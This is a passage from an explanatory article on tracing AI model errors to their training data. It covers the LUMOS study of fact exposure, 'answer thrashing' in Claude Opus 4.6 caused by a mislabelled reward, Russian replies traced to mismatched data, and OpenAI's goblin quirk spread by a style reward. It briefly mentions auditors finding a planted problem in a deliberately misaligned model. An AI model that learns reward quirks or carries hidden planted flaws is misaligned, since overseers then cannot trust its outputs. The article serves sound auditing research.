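4. Have another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, write multiple-choice questions from the passages.
5. Add questions about events after 25 March 2025, which the models could not have seen.
6. Compare the models' accuracy, the consistency of their answers and the scores of probes on their hidden states.

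| Share of questions correct | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent names | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Names that occur once | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Later events, from the RealTime QA collection | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 25%. All three models did far better on frequent names than on names that occur once, so a single mention often wasn't enough for reliable recall. These errors are in addition to the ones in the theory, which concern facts the training text never mentioned.

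The last row probably exaggerates the effect of not having seen a fact. To exclude facts the models might have learned anyway, Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. This filter partly explains the low accuracy on the remaining questions. A gap also appeared without the filter, but its size varied.

Ye and colleagues claim that the 7B model encodes rare facts that it fails to express. For names that occur once, a linear probe scored 84%, compared with 54% for the model's answers. But the two figures are on different scales, like those that Basu and colleagues subtracted, and the probe may only have detected which questions were hard. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale and rely on rankings instead, but the ranked scores still measure different things.

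Ye and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. The 32B model judged its answers correctly for 83.8% of questions from academic papers but only 54.8% of those from RealTime QA, which the researchers interpret as a collapse of self-assessment on unseen content. However, the model had answered 83.0% of the academic questions correctly, so approving every answer would have scored almost as well. The 7B model judged its answers correctly for 28.0% and 61.3% of the same two sets. Rejecting every answer would have scored 24.5% and 66.1%, so these figures suggest excessive doubt more than the overconfidence the paper describes. The researchers note that they did not account for the balance between correct and incorrect answers.

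Exposure mattered less for mathematics. The closest comparison uses two parts of the same collection of school word problems, only one of which was in the training data. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model solved 80.2% of the problems it had trained on and 74.3% of the others, and the 32B model solved 90.1% and 87.6%. This fits Kalai and colleagues' distinction between isolated facts and learnable patterns.

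*LUMOS* can distinguish whether a wrong answer concerns a fact that was in the training text or was missing from it, a difference that is not visible in the output alone. It does not identify which documents led to a particular wrong answer, and counting exact matches misses paraphrases. The comparison is also observational. Names that appear often may belong to subjects that are easier to ask about, so a causal test would require adding or removing mentions and retraining the model.

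### "Answer thrashing" in Claude Opus 4.6

Errors can also originate in the rewards of later training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its February 2026 report on the model's testing, describes what it calls "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning alternated between two candidate answers in a number of cases during training. In the card's example, the model repeatedly calculates the area of a triangle as 24, writes 48, notes the discrepancy and writes 48 again, and its final boxed answer is 48.

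According to the card, this often happened when the model had trained on a problem whose reward label was wrong. Here 24 was correct, but training had rewarded 48 more highly. Anthropic suggests that this created a conflict between a memorised answer and the correct calculation.

The researchers examined the proposed cause with two tools that inspect the model's internals. They used an attribution graph to trace the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model processed the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. They also applied an activation oracle, which describes a model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. One description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48". According to the card, these results support the interpretation that the model had memorised a wrong answer.

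The researchers also used a third tool, sparse autoencoders, and found features related to panic, frustration and admitting mistakes that were active in some of these episodes. The panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought that showed no distress. Anthropic did not observe this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

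The graph and the oracle concern what the model had stored and when that information became active. The incorrect label explains why the model had stored 48, and that label is in the training records, not in the network.

### From a strange output to the data behind it

Evidence from inside a model can also suggest which records to search. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. Anthropic examined these replies with natural language autoencoders, which, like the activation oracle, describe activations in words. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions of activations from early in the prompt presented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that the training data contained English prompts paired with replies in other languages, and later found such data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*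 also reports that the method helped find the data that caused the switching.

OpenAI traced another oddity without using activations. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

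The company then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. Mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with the same words, so the model's own outputs may have helped spread the habit to later training.

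Mentioning goblins too often is a quirk of style, not a false answer. The investigation is also incomplete. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI could not use that model to test the fix. The account also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures.

### Who has the training records

Access to training records goes beyond access to the weights. Checking whether a fact is missing requires searching the pretraining text. Finding a wrong label requires the problems and rewards from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's investigation also used fine-tuning data and records of how people used ChatGPT. Developers of commercial models normally keep these records private, so outsiders cannot check the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI.

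Outside researchers can do this work on models such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish the training text. Ye and colleagues note that their method does not apply directly to closed models, and that results from one open model family may not hold for others. Testing a suspected cause by retraining takes far more computing power than tracing a single answer.

A researcher who has only the weights can still form a useful hypothesis about the cause of an error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that automated investigators using these autoencoders could sometimes identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The experimenters had planted the problem, so they knew the right answer. For an ordinary error in a commercial model, someone with access to the training records would have to confirm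 the hypothesis, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found the mismatched replies.
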